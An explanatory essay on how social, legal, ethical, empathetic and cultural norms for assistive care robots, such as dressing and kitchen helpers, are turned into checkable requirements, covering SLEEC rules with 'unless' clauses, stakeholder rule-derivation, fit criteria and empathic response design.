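# Turning Empathy and Cultural Appropriateness into Checkable Requirements for Assistive Robots

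## What empathy, cultural appropriateness and a checkable requirement mean

An assistive robot helps a person with daily living, care or rehabilitation through physical support, conversation or both. It works close to people, often in private rooms, so they expect it not only to complete its task but also to treat them kindly and respect the way they live. Engineers build the robot to written requirements and test it against them. Work on including kindness and respect in such requirements is new, and much of it concerns robots for the home.

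Suppose a robot helps an older woman dress in the morning, and her family has told the supplier that it should, above all, be considerate. A human carer would know how to act on that. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), who use a dressing robot of this kind as their worked example in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, point out that a carer asks permission before starting, closes the curtains and makes sure the temperature is comfortable as part of the job. A robot does none of this until somebody has put it into the software. An engineer cannot tell from "be considerate" when the instruction applies (all morning, or only while the woman is undressed?) or what the robot should do differently because of it. If the daughter finds the robot brusque and the supplier finds it polite, the instruction gives no way to decide who is right.

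The robot that Townsend and colleagues describe was under development when they wrote. It handles clothes with moving actuators, tracks the user's pose and limbs with cameras, speaks and responds to spoken commands, and connects to the home automation system and a remote support team. The user wears a smart watch that detects falls, because the robot's secondary job is to monitor her well-being. More recently, *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) demonstrates its methods on a robot-assisted dressing system.

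*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a second robot, a prototype kitchen helper from a research project called ALMI. It runs on PAL Robotics' TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, and supports a home user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot fetches the ingredients for a simple pasta dish, reminds the user of the cooking steps, and calls for emergency support if it detects the user lying on the floor. The project team chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Some companion robots mostly talk, and for them consideration is largely a matter of what they say and when.

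### Empathy

Empathy, broadly, is sensing how things are for another person and responding with concern, though in ordinary speech the word can mean any one part of that. A carer helping a woman out of her nightdress may understand that she is embarrassed, feel some of the embarrassment herself, or do something about it, such as holding up a towel and looking away. Psychologists often call these cognitive empathy, affective empathy and compassion. The three do not always go together. A confidence trickster can read people very well without feeling concern for them, and a tired nurse can hold up the towel out of habit.

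The difference matters to someone writing requirements because it determines what can be checked. An observer can see whether the towel went up. An engineer can partly test understanding by counting how often the software labels a distressed voice or face correctly, but has no way to measure shared feeling in a machine. Townsend and colleagues therefore want empathy in the people who design and program the system, and do not try to build it into the robot. They describe empathy as a human ability, dependent on imagination, to be sensitive to whether things go well or badly for other people. The robot can instead have emulated empathy, behaviour that imitates aspects of human empathy with no claim that the machine feels anything.

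One of their examples shows how far this moves the subject away from emotion. Under the heading of dignity, they cite the empathetic principle that people in care should be treated with compassion and have the chance to use the skills they still have. From this they derive the action of arranging the rooms so that the person can move about easily, for instance by leaving doors open. Anyone can check whether a door is open, but it is harder to judge whether leaving it open is compassionate. That probably depends on why the door is open and whether the person wanted it open.

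### Customs and the person

A robot's conduct is culturally appropriate when it fits the customs and values of the particular person it assists. These are easy to confuse with the norms of the person's group. Townsend and colleagues describe cultural norms as the meanings and expectations that members of a group share, such as the proper way to dress, greet or address somebody. A designer can learn these group norms from religious doctrine, cultural texts, and members and leaders of the community.

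Suppose the woman is a retired professor from a place where younger people address their elders by title, so by custom they would call her "Professor". She, however, has asked everyone in the house to call her Joan. A robot that keeps using the title is right about the culture but still rude to her. The same can happen in more serious matters. Townsend and colleagues suggest that a care routine should include help with religious vestments, and also cite the principle that people in care should be able to choose the support they receive. A devout man may want the vestments every day, only on feast days, or no longer at all.

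Cultural competence is the ability to give care that suits people of different backgrounds. It requires knowing some customs, noticing which of them matter to the person receiving care, and adapting one's conduct to fit. Townsend and colleagues concede that people are not always culturally competent and often disagree about how a principle applies. A developer can load a table of customs into a robot before delivery and ask members of the community whether the entries are true. But the robot has to learn Joan's wishes from Joan, and the test is whether it changes its behaviour after she corrects it. The robot should use custom as a first guess and replace it with what the person tells it.

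### Requirements that somebody can check

A checkable requirement states a condition, an expected behaviour, and a procedure for determining whether the behaviour occurred. Clemson University's *Checklist* for good requirements covers whether a clear, unambiguous pass or fail criterion can be defined, and whether inspection, analysis, demonstration or test could establish that the system meets the requirement. A requirement such as "be considerate" meets none of these criteria.

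Long before care robots, engineers had trouble with vague words such as "secure" and "user-friendly". In *A Risk-Based, Value-Oriented Approach to Quality Requirements*, Glinz (2008) lists what goes wrong when such words stay vague. The developers may deliver less than people expected, or more than they needed and at a higher price. The two sides may also disagree about whether the system meets the requirement, with no criterion to settle the matter. In his example, a customer asks for a "highly available" system and means day and night, seven days a week, while the developers take it to mean at least 23 hours per working day.

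One response is to accept that such qualities come in degrees. Chung, Nixon and colleagues (2000), in *Non-Functional Requirements in Software Engineering*, treat each of them as a softgoal, a goal that a design can meet well enough without meeting it absolutely. They took the underlying idea, satisficing, from Herbert Simon, who used it for solutions that are good enough even if they are not the best possible. The book's chapter *The NFR Framework in Action* works through a credit card system:

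- The developer puts "secure accounts" at the top of a graph and splits it into integrity, confidentiality and availability.
- Below these come design choices that somebody could actually build, such as asking for a PIN, comparing signatures or requiring additional identification.
- Links record whether each choice helps or hurts the goals above it. Requiring additional identification helps to establish who the user is, and it makes access less friendly.
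- The developer picks among the choices, writes down the reasons, and works back up the graph to judge whether the top goals come out well enough.

The same graph would suit the dressing robot. Consideration might split into privacy, comfort and having a say in what happens. Closing the curtains serves privacy. Asking before every garment gives the woman a say, but may annoy her by the fourth garment. The graph shows this trade-off, which a flat list of rules would hide, but it does not produce a verdict that everybody must accept. In the chapter's account, the evaluation is only partly automatic and the developer stays in control, so someone other than the person being dressed decides whether the robot is considerate enough.

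Suzanne and James Robertson, two requirements consultants, argue for adding a measurement to a requirement to make it firmer. They call this measurement a fit criterion. In *Mastering the Requirements Process*, Robertson and Robertson (2012) point out that nobody can test a delivered rope against the words "of a suitable size", but anyone can check that it has a diameter of 2 centimetres and a length of 2 metres. In *Atomic Requirements*, Robertson and Robertson (2009) define a fit criterion as a measurement for testing, without relying on anyone's opinion, whether a solution fits the original requirement. Their example is a library system that must identify a borrower's outstanding books, where the fit criterion counts a book as outstanding if its loan expires today or earlier. The original wording didn't specify whether a book due today is outstanding, and now that the criterion does, a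 librarian can object if the rule is wrong.

For human qualities the measurement usually takes the form of a threshold. *Software Usability*, a paper on usability requirements, gives the common pattern: a certain percentage of a sample of users should complete a certain percentage of the tasks, within so many minutes and with no more than so many errors. *Software Usability* adds that the formal experiments behind such figures make the method costly. Glinz asks for a scale, a measuring procedure, a planned value and a lowest acceptable value. Along these lines, "be considerate" might become:

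> Before the robot first touches the user or her clothes, it must have asked whether to begin and received a yes, the curtains must be shut, and the room must be within one degree of the temperature she chose. An observer follows 20 dressing sessions with a checklist; ten of them start with open curtains and a cold room. The robot passes if every session that goes ahead has a yes and shut curtains, and if the temperature is right in at least 18 of the 20 sessions.

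The numbers are only an illustration, and in a real project the woman, her carers and the supplier would have to agree on them. Still, the daughter and the supplier can now look at the same requirement and see that something is missing, because a robot could pass all 20 sessions and drag a sleeve over a stiff shoulder each time. Glinz warns that a team that measures a few selected aspects of a quality and neglects the rest can end up with a worse system than if it had measured nothing. Trying to measure everything is not an easy solution either. By his count, an international standard for software quality broke "user friendly" into 28 measurable parts, but it still lacked the figure that would matter most on a website where casual customers track their orders, which is how often they fail or give up.

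He advises spending the effort where failure would do most harm to the people who matter most, and leaving unwritten what everybody already understands, just as a car buyer doesn't specify that the car should have an engine. Two experienced carers can leave consideration unwritten in this way. Doing so with a robot is risky, because the family and the supplier may both think closing the curtains is too obvious to mention, and then nobody programs the robot to do it.

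### Verification and validation

Verification shows that the robot meets its written requirements, while validation shows that those requirements capture what people need. Suppose the woman likes to look out at the garden while she dresses, and no neighbour can see in. The robot shuts the curtains 20 times out of 20 and passes its test, but annoys her each time. Verification has succeeded even though the requirement is wrong. Further testing against that requirement will not reveal the fault, so somebody has to ask her what she wants.

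Writers on norms for robots do not always use "validated" this way. In the process that Calinescu and colleagues set out, rules count as validated after a formal check for problems such as conflicts, redundancies and gaps, which stakeholders help to fix. This check is useful, but rules can be consistent and still exclude the garden.

### SLEEC rules

Her curtains need an exception, and the SLEEC approach mainly provides a way to write rules with exceptions. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, a grouping that came out of work led by the University of York. The University of York's *£3M awarded to interdisciplinary project to improve socio-technical resilience and trustworthiness* (2020), a news item about a project across five universities, already names the five kinds of norm together. Townsend and colleagues, all at York, followed in 2022 with a process for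 deriving rules from principles. They keep the five categories separate so that designers overlook nothing, but they draw no sharp boundaries between them. Joan's title, for example, could count as social or cultural.

A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless", where the "unless" clause, or defeater, cancels or replaces the response. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a paper on a tool for checking such rules, starts with a simple rule that the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to. A designer might add "unless the user is undressed", then reconsider that exception for a woman with a private garden. Calinescu and colleagues give a complete rule for the kitchen robot. When a meal is due, the robot informs the user within ten minutes, unless she is occupied, in which case it reminds her later.

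A rule in this form gives the condition and the expected behaviour, but not a way to check them. Sometimes that is easy to add, since a clock can show whether ten minutes have passed. In other cases it is still missing. The Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, which publishes rules for the same robot, lists "CalibrateSpeech" and "AgentHasAppropriateAppearance" among the events those rules can mention. An engineer can record that the robot carried out a step called "CalibrateSpeech", but needs a separate criterion to judge whether it then spoke in a way that suited the listener.

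## Deriving rules from principles of care

Someone has to decide which rules a robot should follow before anyone can check them. If an engineer wrote the rules alone, the woman the robot dresses would have to live with the engineer's idea of consideration. Townsend and colleagues propose that a mixed group start from broad principles, such as privacy, and work down to rules for one particular robot. The group may include users, carers, health practitioners, advocacy groups, designers, lawyers, philosophers and community leaders. The robot follows only rules that people have written. Townsend and colleagues do not see this as a drawback, since families will probably want assurance that moral principles govern a robot before they trust it with an elderly relative.

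The process has five stages:

| Stage | Who takes part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify principles | Stakeholders from all the fields concerned | The robot's purpose and setting; ethics, law, codes of conduct and custom | The principles that matter for this robot |
| Map proxies to capabilities | Roboticists, who explain what the robot can do, and stakeholders | The principles and a list of capabilities | A map between the two, and preliminary rules without exceptions |
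| Find concerns | Stakeholders and domain experts | One preliminary rule at a time | The norms that the rule could harm |
| Resolve conflicts | Stakeholders and rule-writers | The rule and the competing norms | An "unless" clause, if the group can settle on one |
| Label and reassess | Stakeholders, who negotiate the trade-offs | The extended rule | A label, a record of what the rule helps and harms, and any new concerns |

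The last three stages form a loop. Each time the group adds an exception, it looks for problems that the exception might cause, and it moves on to the next preliminary rule only when nobody raises further concerns.

### Choosing the principles

Townsend and colleagues begin with a list by W. D. Ross, an early twentieth-century British moral philosopher. Ross held that people have seven basic duties: to keep promises, make amends, show gratitude, avoid doing harm, do good, improve themselves and be just. He did not rank them in advance. Philosophers still argue about whether the list could be shorter, and a utilitarian would derive all seven duties from doing good. Townsend and colleagues take no side, and use the list to notice what the robot might get wrong, for which a long list is safer than a short one.

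They then add principles that Ross left out, such as respect for autonomy, along with legal rights, professional codes, religious teaching and the views of experts and the public. From these the group keeps what is relevant to the robot in its setting. For the dressing robot, that means beneficence (doing the user good), non-maleficence (not harming her), autonomy and privacy. The same principle may matter more, or apply differently, in another setting, such as a system that approves loans.

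A single norm can lead to quite different actions. Townsend and colleagues illustrate this with dignity in adult care:

| Kind of norm | Principle | Example action |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Respect and support the person's identity | Address her by her preferred title, such as Dr, Professor or Rabbi |
| Legal | Ensure her privacy, autonomy, independence and involvement in the community | Keep sensitive personal information confidential unless she permits disclosure |
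| Ethical | Let her choose the care and support she receives | Let her do what she prefers to do herself, such as making her own tea |
| Empathetic | Treat her with compassion and let her use the skills she has | Arrange the rooms so that she can move about easily, for example by leaving doors open |
| Cultural | Help her keep to a way of life that her religion requires | Include help with religious vestments in the care routine |

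Four of the principles come from British regulations and publications on care. The cultural one comes from a study of how health care staff preserve the dignity of migrant patients near the end of life.

The entries in the right-hand column don't follow mechanically from those in the middle one. Compassion could equally have produced a rule about dressing the woman slowly. Townsend and colleagues accept this, and say applying a principle always takes judgement and may lead people to revise it. The actions can also conflict. An open bedroom door helps the woman move about but exposes her while she dresses, so a group that wrote only the empathetic rule would create a privacy problem.

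### Matching principles to what the robot can do

A motor or a loudspeaker cannot "respect autonomy". The group therefore looks for a proxy, something within the robot's reach that stands in for the principle. Townsend and colleagues give six for the dressing robot:

- For autonomy, the user's assent or consent, and the instructions she gives.
- For non-maleficence, her physical well-being and her psychological well-being.
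- For privacy, keeping her out of sight while she is undressed, and handling her data properly.

Some of these proxies are more concrete than others. A microphone can pick up spoken assent, although a person may say yes because they are tired or frightened. Psychological well-being is nearly as vague as the principle it stands for, so a rule can refer to it only once the robot has some further capability, such as detecting distress.

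Next, the roboticists explain what the hardware and software can do, and the group discusses how each capability might serve or harm a principle. They ask four questions: how far the principle extends, what it consists of, what it protects in this case and how the robot could put it into practice. Voice recognition serves autonomy because it lets the user give instructions and assent. The health professionals in the example connect speech with the user's psychological health because it lets the robot reassure her.

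The mapping also helps identify unintended effects. A camera raises a larger privacy concern than an infrared motion sensor doing the same job, because the sensor reveals little about the person in the room. Privacy is also why the robot can call its remote support team by voice alone, since the user may be undressed when the robot needs help.

Wherever a capability touches a principle or its proxy, the group can write a preliminary rule. Townsend and colleagues give three:

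- When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them.
- When the robot cannot find a garment, it informs the user.
- When the user is distressed and fully dressed, the robot calls support by video.

The last of these is useless on a robot that cannot detect distress. The group must then drop the rule or ask the engineers to add the capability. Calinescu and colleagues include this exchange in their own process. Some capabilities introduce new norms. For example, a camera that recognises care home residents raises the question of privacy, both for them and for anyone else in view. A norm can also make a further capability necessary, so if a robot can tell that a patient is unwell, the duty of care means it also needs a way to alert a carer.

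The ALMI kitchen robot gained several capabilities in this way. Work on its norms suggested four additions for the cooking task, which Calinescu and colleagues trace to beneficence and autonomy:

- a timer that tells the robot when the user's scheduled meal is due
- a way to notify her
- a check on whether she is busy with something personal
- a way to put the reminder off until later

The timer is for her benefit, because a person with a cognitive impairment may forget to eat. The check and the delay protect her autonomy, since without them the robot would interrupt her prayers or a phone call from her son to announce lunch. The team also added a check on whether she assents before the robot calls emergency support after a fall. Examining the resulting emergency rules later showed that the robot also had to be able to tell whether a fallen person is responsive.

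Adding a capability usually creates new problems. To know that the user is busy, the robot has to watch or listen to her, which raises the privacy question again. Calinescu and colleagues let the group add a capability that a rule needs or remove one that causes too much trouble. They conclude that nobody can build an acceptable robot for the task with the technology and money available if the group never reaches a stable combination of capabilities and rules.

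### The curtain rule, step by step

Townsend and colleagues take the curtain rule through the remaining stages. The preliminary rule is that the robot opens the curtains whenever the user tells it to, which serves her autonomy. The group then asks whom the rule could harm, and notices that privacy is a concern during a dressing session because the user may be undressed. The group can use formal aids at this stage, such as a data protection or human rights impact assessment, but in this case imagining the situation is enough to identify the problem.

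The group keeps the rule but now has a conflict, which Townsend and colleagues define as two actions that the robot ought to perform but cannot perform together. The robot cannot both obey the user by opening the curtains and protect her privacy by keeping them shut. To choose, the group judges which principle is more salient, meaning that it matters more in this setting. There is no fixed ranking, and privacy might matter less in a robot that only cooks. The group judges that privacy matters more for dressing, so it writes a defeater. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and tells her why.

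At the last stage the group records what the change helps and harms, and how severely. Privacy gains, and so does explainability, because the robot gives a reason. Autonomy loses. The user may also become very upset when a machine in her own bedroom refuses a simple instruction, and the group rates this risk to her psychological health as high. The rule goes round the loop again and comes out with a second defeater:

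| Version of the rule | What the robot does | What gains | What loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Opens the curtains when told to | Autonomy | Privacy, if she is undressed |
| Unless she is undressed | Keeps them closed and explains why | Privacy, explainability | Autonomy, psychological health |
| Unless she is highly distressed | Opens them after all | Autonomy, psychological health | Privacy |

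The complete rule is that the robot opens the curtains when told to, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. The last clause that applies decides what the robot does, and *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives rules of this kind a precise logical form. Both defeaters (the "unless" clauses) are labelled "ethical" and "social". No example rule in the paper is labelled "empathetic", even though responding to someone's distress is close to empathy. This fits Townsend and colleagues' view that empathy underlies the other norms, but it also means that nobody could find the empathetic rules by searching the labels.

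Under the finished rule, the robot refuses a calm request to open the curtains but grants a shouted one, so it may teach its user to shout. The rule also protects her privacy whether or not she wants it protected. In the dignity table she may permit the robot to disclose confidential information, but here she has no way to say that she knows she is undressed and wants the curtains open anyway, as the woman with the private garden would need to do every morning. A clause allowing this seems an obvious addition.

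Another rule in the same paper contains an exception that the first curtain rule lacks. It requires the robot to close the curtains when dressing the user, unless the room is on the third floor or above, where presumably nobody can see in. On the fourth floor, therefore, the robot may dress her with the curtains open, but if they are already closed and she asks for daylight, it refuses to open them. The omission is easy to overlook because neither rule looks wrong alone. Townsend and colleagues mention one further exception to the first rule, for a room with the lights off at night, and clearly do not regard their version as finished.

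### When to stop

Somebody can always think of another exception. The window cleaner may be outside, or the woman may have a visitor. Townsend and colleagues argue that the group should not try to list every case. A principle with all its exceptions built in would be too long for anyone to learn or use, and they doubt that people could formulate one. They also want the discussion to end at some point, because people with limited time have to use the result.

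Their stopping rule has two versions. The group may stop when it is reasonably obvious that refining the rule would add nothing relevant, or when developing the argument further would not increase anyone's confidence in it. Both depend on what the group's members can imagine. Engineers might run out of ideas about curtains in ten minutes, and a home carer could then name three more problems from last week. It seems sensible to bring in somebody new before stopping, although the stopping rule does not require it.

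*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes trials with small groups, one of them made up of a philosopher and a psychologist. In one trial, a group that followed a structured method for writing requirements produced 57, too many to check by hand. In another, the stakeholders examined whether their requirements would fail to prevent harms or would restrict the system too much, which gave them confidence that they had written "enough". Their confidence is useful evidence about when people feel ready to stop, but it does not show that the rules covered what a user would have cared about, because people can only check for protection against harms that somebody has already named.

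Four years after the original process, Calinescu and colleagues still list deciding when a set of rules is sufficient as an open problem, and they call for formal stopping criteria. Until such criteria exist, a supplier would do well to treat the rules as provisional and review them after the robot has been in the house for a few weeks. The 2022 process allows for this, since any rule can be revised in light of new information.

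### When people disagree

Suppose the daughter wants the curtains shut during dressing and her mother wants them open. Townsend and colleagues do not promise that discussion will produce agreement, and they warn that it may reveal a deeper disagreement than anyone expected. They value discussion because it makes the resulting rules legitimate. It also helps clarify what the dispute is about. If both women agree that no stranger should see the mother undressed, the only remaining question is whether anyone can see in from the garden, which they can settle by looking from there.

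Other disputes remain even when everyone agrees on the facts. If a user refuses to get dressed or take her medicine, one person may prioritize her right to decide and another her health. Townsend and colleagues say the group should identify such conflicts openly and agree on a policy for proceeding without resolving them. They do not give a voting procedure or say whose view counts most. There is a strong case for letting the user decide a dispute about the curtains in her own bedroom.

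Calinescu and colleagues add the option of ending the project without deploying the robot if the group cannot complete a stage, even after returning to an earlier one. This can happen because the group disagrees over the requirements, a necessary capability is unaffordable, or the robot is no longer much use once the team has removed its objectionable features. The researchers count cancellation as a positive outcome because it prevents a robot from violating norms and may show where regulation or technology needs work.

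This safeguard is valuable, particularly against a supplier who has spent the money and wants to ship. But cancelling can also harm the intended user. A woman who cannot dress alone may have to wait in her nightdress until noon for a human carer. If she wants the robot despite its faults and the committee cannot agree, cancellation overrides her choice, even though her autonomy is one of the norms that cancelling is meant to protect. A robot with fewer functions, which fetches clothes but leaves the curtains alone, might avoid the dispute.

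### Who has written the rules so far

The legitimacy of the process depends on who has taken part. Townsend and colleagues describe their dressing example as a proof of concept. They explain what stakeholders do at each stage, but don't say how many people took part or report any study in which users judged the rules.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool for finding faults in rules, contains the largest collection. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote its 233 rules for nine systems, including the dressing robot and the ALMI robot. All eight co-authored the paper, although Feng and colleagues kept them apart from the tool's developers. The group included no residents, patients or paid carers.

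Five of the eight worked on the dressing robot and produced 31 rules with 39 defeaters. Four worked on the ALMI robot and produced 39 rules with 8 defeaters. Dressing may need more exceptions than cooking because it involves touch and nakedness. The difference may equally come from the people who wrote the rules. It is hard to tell without a second group writing rules for the same robot.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* reports an evaluation of its rule-writing tool with a similarly small team of four stakeholders from different disciplines. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) follows the 2022 process to derive nine rules for a humanoid robot that supports diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. The nine rules exclude severe physical problems, which the researchers deliberately left to the robot's default mission software.

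Potential users and carers helped to choose the ALMI robot's tasks in Barcelona, but Calinescu and colleagues do not say how many took part. Choosing tasks also differs from writing or judging rules. Someone can agree that a robot should remind her about lunch and still object to the way it decides that she is busy. It is unclear whether residents, patients or carers have written or judged SLEEC rules in any other study. So far, lawyers, philosophers and engineers have shown that they can write rules together, but there is little evidence on whether the people in the care home would have written the same ones.

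### A patient who refuses her medicine

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) examines a harder conflict than the one over the curtains. In its hypothetical case, a care robot reminds a user to take her medicine and she refuses. Respecting her autonomy means leaving her alone, while preventing harm may mean trying again. The paper uses the case to show how a group could record the reasoning behind its choice.

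Townsend and colleagues do this with a decision ladder, a diagram that splits a decision into steps. The steps up the left side begin when a timer sounds. The robot tells the user that her medicine is due, she refuses, and the robot works out what kind of medicine it is. At the top, somebody compares the options with the goals. The steps down the right side turn the choice into tasks and procedures, and finally into action. Townsend and colleagues give the robot the lower parts of both sides, where it responds to cues or follows stored rules. They reserve the top for people, as it requires a grasp of the wider situation and the likely consequences.

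Stakeholders make the moral choice beforehand and the robot only carries it out, although the title suggests that robot and user settle the conflict between them. The user's part in the interaction is to refuse. To make the choice fairer, Townsend and colleagues ask stakeholders to decide as if they did not know their own place in society, a condition the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. A doctor, for example, would have to consider that she might be the patient.

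They word four rules for what the robot does after a refusal:

- If the medicine is critical and urgent, such as an asthma inhaler, it administers the medicine and calls support immediately.
- If the medicine is critical but the urgency is moderate or low, as with an antibiotic, it stands off for two hours before administering it and calling support.
- If the medicine is not critical, such as a vitamin, it does not administer it and counts the refusal.
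- If the count for a non-critical medicine reaches ten, it contacts support and resets the counter.

Townsend and colleagues also caution against deciding such cases by adding up the points for and against, because considerations interact and their importance changes with the context. The same caution applies to the curtain rule. Having two gains and only one loss does not make its final version right, because a user may care more about the loss.

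The medicine rules depend on how critical the drug is, how urgent the dose is and how often the user has refused. They leave out whether she understands what she is refusing, which a nurse would want to find out first. They also leave out her reason for refusing, such as feeling sick or having already taken the tablet. Townsend and colleagues leave open how a robot would give an inhaler to someone who pushes it away. They describe the example as fairly straightforward and do not claim that the choices in it are morally correct.

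Stakeholders have not yet supplied the choices at the top of the ladder. Townsend and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest semi-structured interviews with domain experts. Early in the paper they include patients among the people who could say which goal should come first, but their closing discussion names doctors, nurses and carers as the stakeholders. Patients who have refused a tablet would know things about refusal that these professionals do not, and the interviews could easily include them.

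The paper then translates its worded rules into code, but the two versions differ. In the code, the two-hour exception applies only when urgency is below medium, so a medicine of medium urgency gets the one-minute deadline meant for an inhaler. The worded rule has the robot wait two hours before administering the medicine, whereas the code lets it act at any point within two hours, including immediately. For a vitamin, the code requires the robot to count the refusal but not to withhold the tablet, so a robot that recorded her refusal and gave her the vitamin anyway would satisfy the code, even though the group had decided to respect her refusal.

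## Specifying empathic behaviour

Suppose a care home resident starts to cry while a robot guides her arm into a cardigan. Her shoulder may hurt, she may hate needing help, or the cardigan may remind her of somebody. A human carer would usually stop before finding out why. For a robot to do the same, an engineer has to describe what the carer does in enough detail that software can follow it and somebody can check afterwards whether it did.

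"Respond kindly if she cries" leaves most of that detail open. A fuller version might look like this:

| What the requirement has to settle | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| What the robot should notice | Sobbing, tears, or the resident pulling her arm away |
| How soon it should respond | It stops moving the sleeve within one second and speaks within five |
| What it may say or do | It tells her that it has stopped, asks whether anything hurts, and offers to wait, carry on or call a carer |
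| When it should stop | It gives up dressing if she says no, and stops talking if she wants quiet or leaves two questions unanswered |
| When it should fetch a person | At once if she reports pain or asks for someone, and otherwise if she is still crying after two minutes |

The figures are only a starting point for residents and carers to debate. A one-second limit protects a resident's sore shoulder, but a robot that reacts so fast will also stop when she coughs or laughs, and repeated interruptions while being dressed are unpleasant too. How well a robot can tell crying from coughing is a separate problem.

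"Stop" also needs a definition. A resident with one arm in a sleeve is cold, half exposed and perhaps unable to free herself, so a robot that only stops moving may make things worse. The robot should loosen its hold on the fabric, keep supporting her arm and, if it can, lay a blanket over her. When it calls a carer, it should use voice only, because she is not fully dressed.

The robot asks her why she is crying, as a carer who had just met her would. Nothing in the table requires it to know the reason already.

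### Four ways to write the requirement

An engineer can put these answers into several forms, and each calls for different evidence.

| Form | Requirement for the crying resident | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and response | When she starts to cry during dressing, the robot stops moving the garment within one second and asks within five whether anything hurts, unless it is holding her arm up, in which case it lowers the arm first | Video and robot logs from 20 sessions in which an actor cries at unannounced moments |
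| Prohibition | While she is crying, the robot must not resume dressing without her agreement, tell her to stop crying, or claim to know how she feels | Logs and transcripts, where one breach is enough to show failure |
| Minimum rating | After a month's use, at least 16 of 20 residents agree that the robot treats them kindly when they are upset, and nobody strongly disagrees | Interviews by someone who does not work for the supplier |
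| Duty on the design process | Before the first trial, the supplier asks six residents who need help with dressing, and three carers, what helps when somebody cries, and records what it changed as a result | Dated interview notes, and design changes that an auditor can trace back to them |

The trigger rule is the easiest to test because most of it can be checked with a clock and a camera. The test uses an actor, since nobody should make a resident cry for it. This is its weak point, because an actor's sobbing may be louder and clearer than the quiet crying of a woman with dementia.

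A single breach shows that a robot violates a prohibition, but confirming that it complies takes many trials. If a robot commits no breach in *n* independent trials, its true breach rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Twenty clean sessions are therefore compatible with a breach in roughly one session out of seven, and it takes about 300 to lower that limit to one in a hundred. Engineers can provide a stronger guarantee for the robot's movements by building the controller so that the sleeve cannot move again until the software has recorded a yes. They have no comparable way to guarantee what the robot says if a language model composes the sentences.

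The rating picks up failures that the first two forms miss, such as a robot that stops on time but then asks "Does anything hurt?" in a flat, mechanical voice. It has problems besides the choice of scale. The residents who cry most may be the least able to answer an interviewer, and a resident who is grateful for any help may give a brusque robot full marks. An engineer also can't tell from a poor rating what to fix.

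The design duty applies to the people who make the robot, and Townsend and colleagues want the empathy to come from them. The duty sets no requirements for the robot's behaviour, so a supplier could interview nine people, file the notes and still build an unpleasant robot.

### A category of rule, or a skill in writing rules?

Townsend and colleagues write that designers can use empathetic rules to encode what people in a given setting regard as caring or compassionate behaviour. They expect a dressing robot to need such rules when the user's emotional state calls for compassion or help. Yet they label no rule "empathetic" in their worked table, not even the rule that the robot must inform the user when it uses emotion recognition to detect distress, and they omit the category when they explain the labelling stage.

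The omission makes sense if, as they hold, empathy underlies the other norms. Empathy would then be a skill that people bring to every rule, and a separate label would add nothing.

One of their own rules supports this view. When the robot refuses to open the curtains, it tells the user that "the curtains cannot be opened while you, the user, are undressed". This is probably placeholder text, and the rule behind it is considerate, but anyone who imagined hearing that sentence in their own bedroom would have rewritten it. A group that treated empathy as a separate category could easily miss the problem, because the rule belongs under privacy.

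On the other hand, an empty column prompts people to fill it. The suggestion to leave doors open for someone who wants to move about came from asking what compassion adds to dignity. A lawyer and an engineer working through privacy and consent might never have thought of it.

The two views are compatible if the label has a narrow meaning. A group could reserve "empathetic" for rules whose condition refers to how the person feels, and separately have someone read every rule from the point of view of the person it affects. The curtain exception for a highly distressed user would then carry the label, but the open doors would not. A narrow label would also let engineers pull out every rule that depends on the distress detector if it turned out to be unreliable.

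### Detecting an emotion, selecting a response, expressing it

Robots gave empathic responses long before they could hold a conversation. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) reviews this work from the early 1990s onwards. Natural language was then an unsolved problem, so researchers worked mostly with faces, posture and tone of voice.

The architecture they describe has three stages. The system first detects a person's emotion, or its cause, from video, sound or touch. A behaviour controller then selects a response, and the robot expresses it through its face, body or voice. Many controllers relied on appraisal models, which infer an emotion from how an event affects a person's goals. If the resident wants to get dressed without pain and the sleeve catches on her elbow, the model infers distress.

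Lim and Yalçin argue that the level of empathy depends on the middle stage. A robot that sees a person's sad face and copies it is only mirroring, which corresponds to affective empathy. A robot that connects the person's sad face with their caught sleeve and loosens the sleeve is imitating cognitive empathy.

The studies they review suggest that expression matters a good deal:

- The Sensitive Artificial Listener, a conversational character that reacted to users' faces and voices in real time, did better on preference, engagement and appropriateness than versions with an expressionless voice and face.
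- In a controlled study of a virtual health counsellor, participants strongly preferred the empathic version to a neutral one and to plain text.
- With M-Path, another virtual character, facial expressions alone were enough for people to perceive affective empathy, and adding words made no significant difference.
- MAX, a virtual character that played a game against people, cheered when they won. They found this odd in an opponent, but a version with no emotions irritated them most, and a calming gesture reduced their frustration.

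Most of these users were playing, chatting or getting advice, and none was partly undressed, so the results do not transfer directly to the resident. The MAX result is still useful for writing requirements. Cheering would suit a robot guiding a physiotherapy exercise, but a robot playing against the user should not do it, so a rule about encouragement has to specify the activities it applies to.

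In *Towards Empathetic Planning*, Shvo and McIlraith (2019) extended the selection stage with an agent that plans its actions from what the other person believes and feels, using a logic that represents beliefs separately from facts. Suppose the resident is crying because she thinks she has missed her daughter's visit, which is actually tomorrow. A robot that only detects sadness will soothe her. If it also represents her mistaken belief, it can tell her what day it is. The robot would first have to learn what she believes, probably by asking her.

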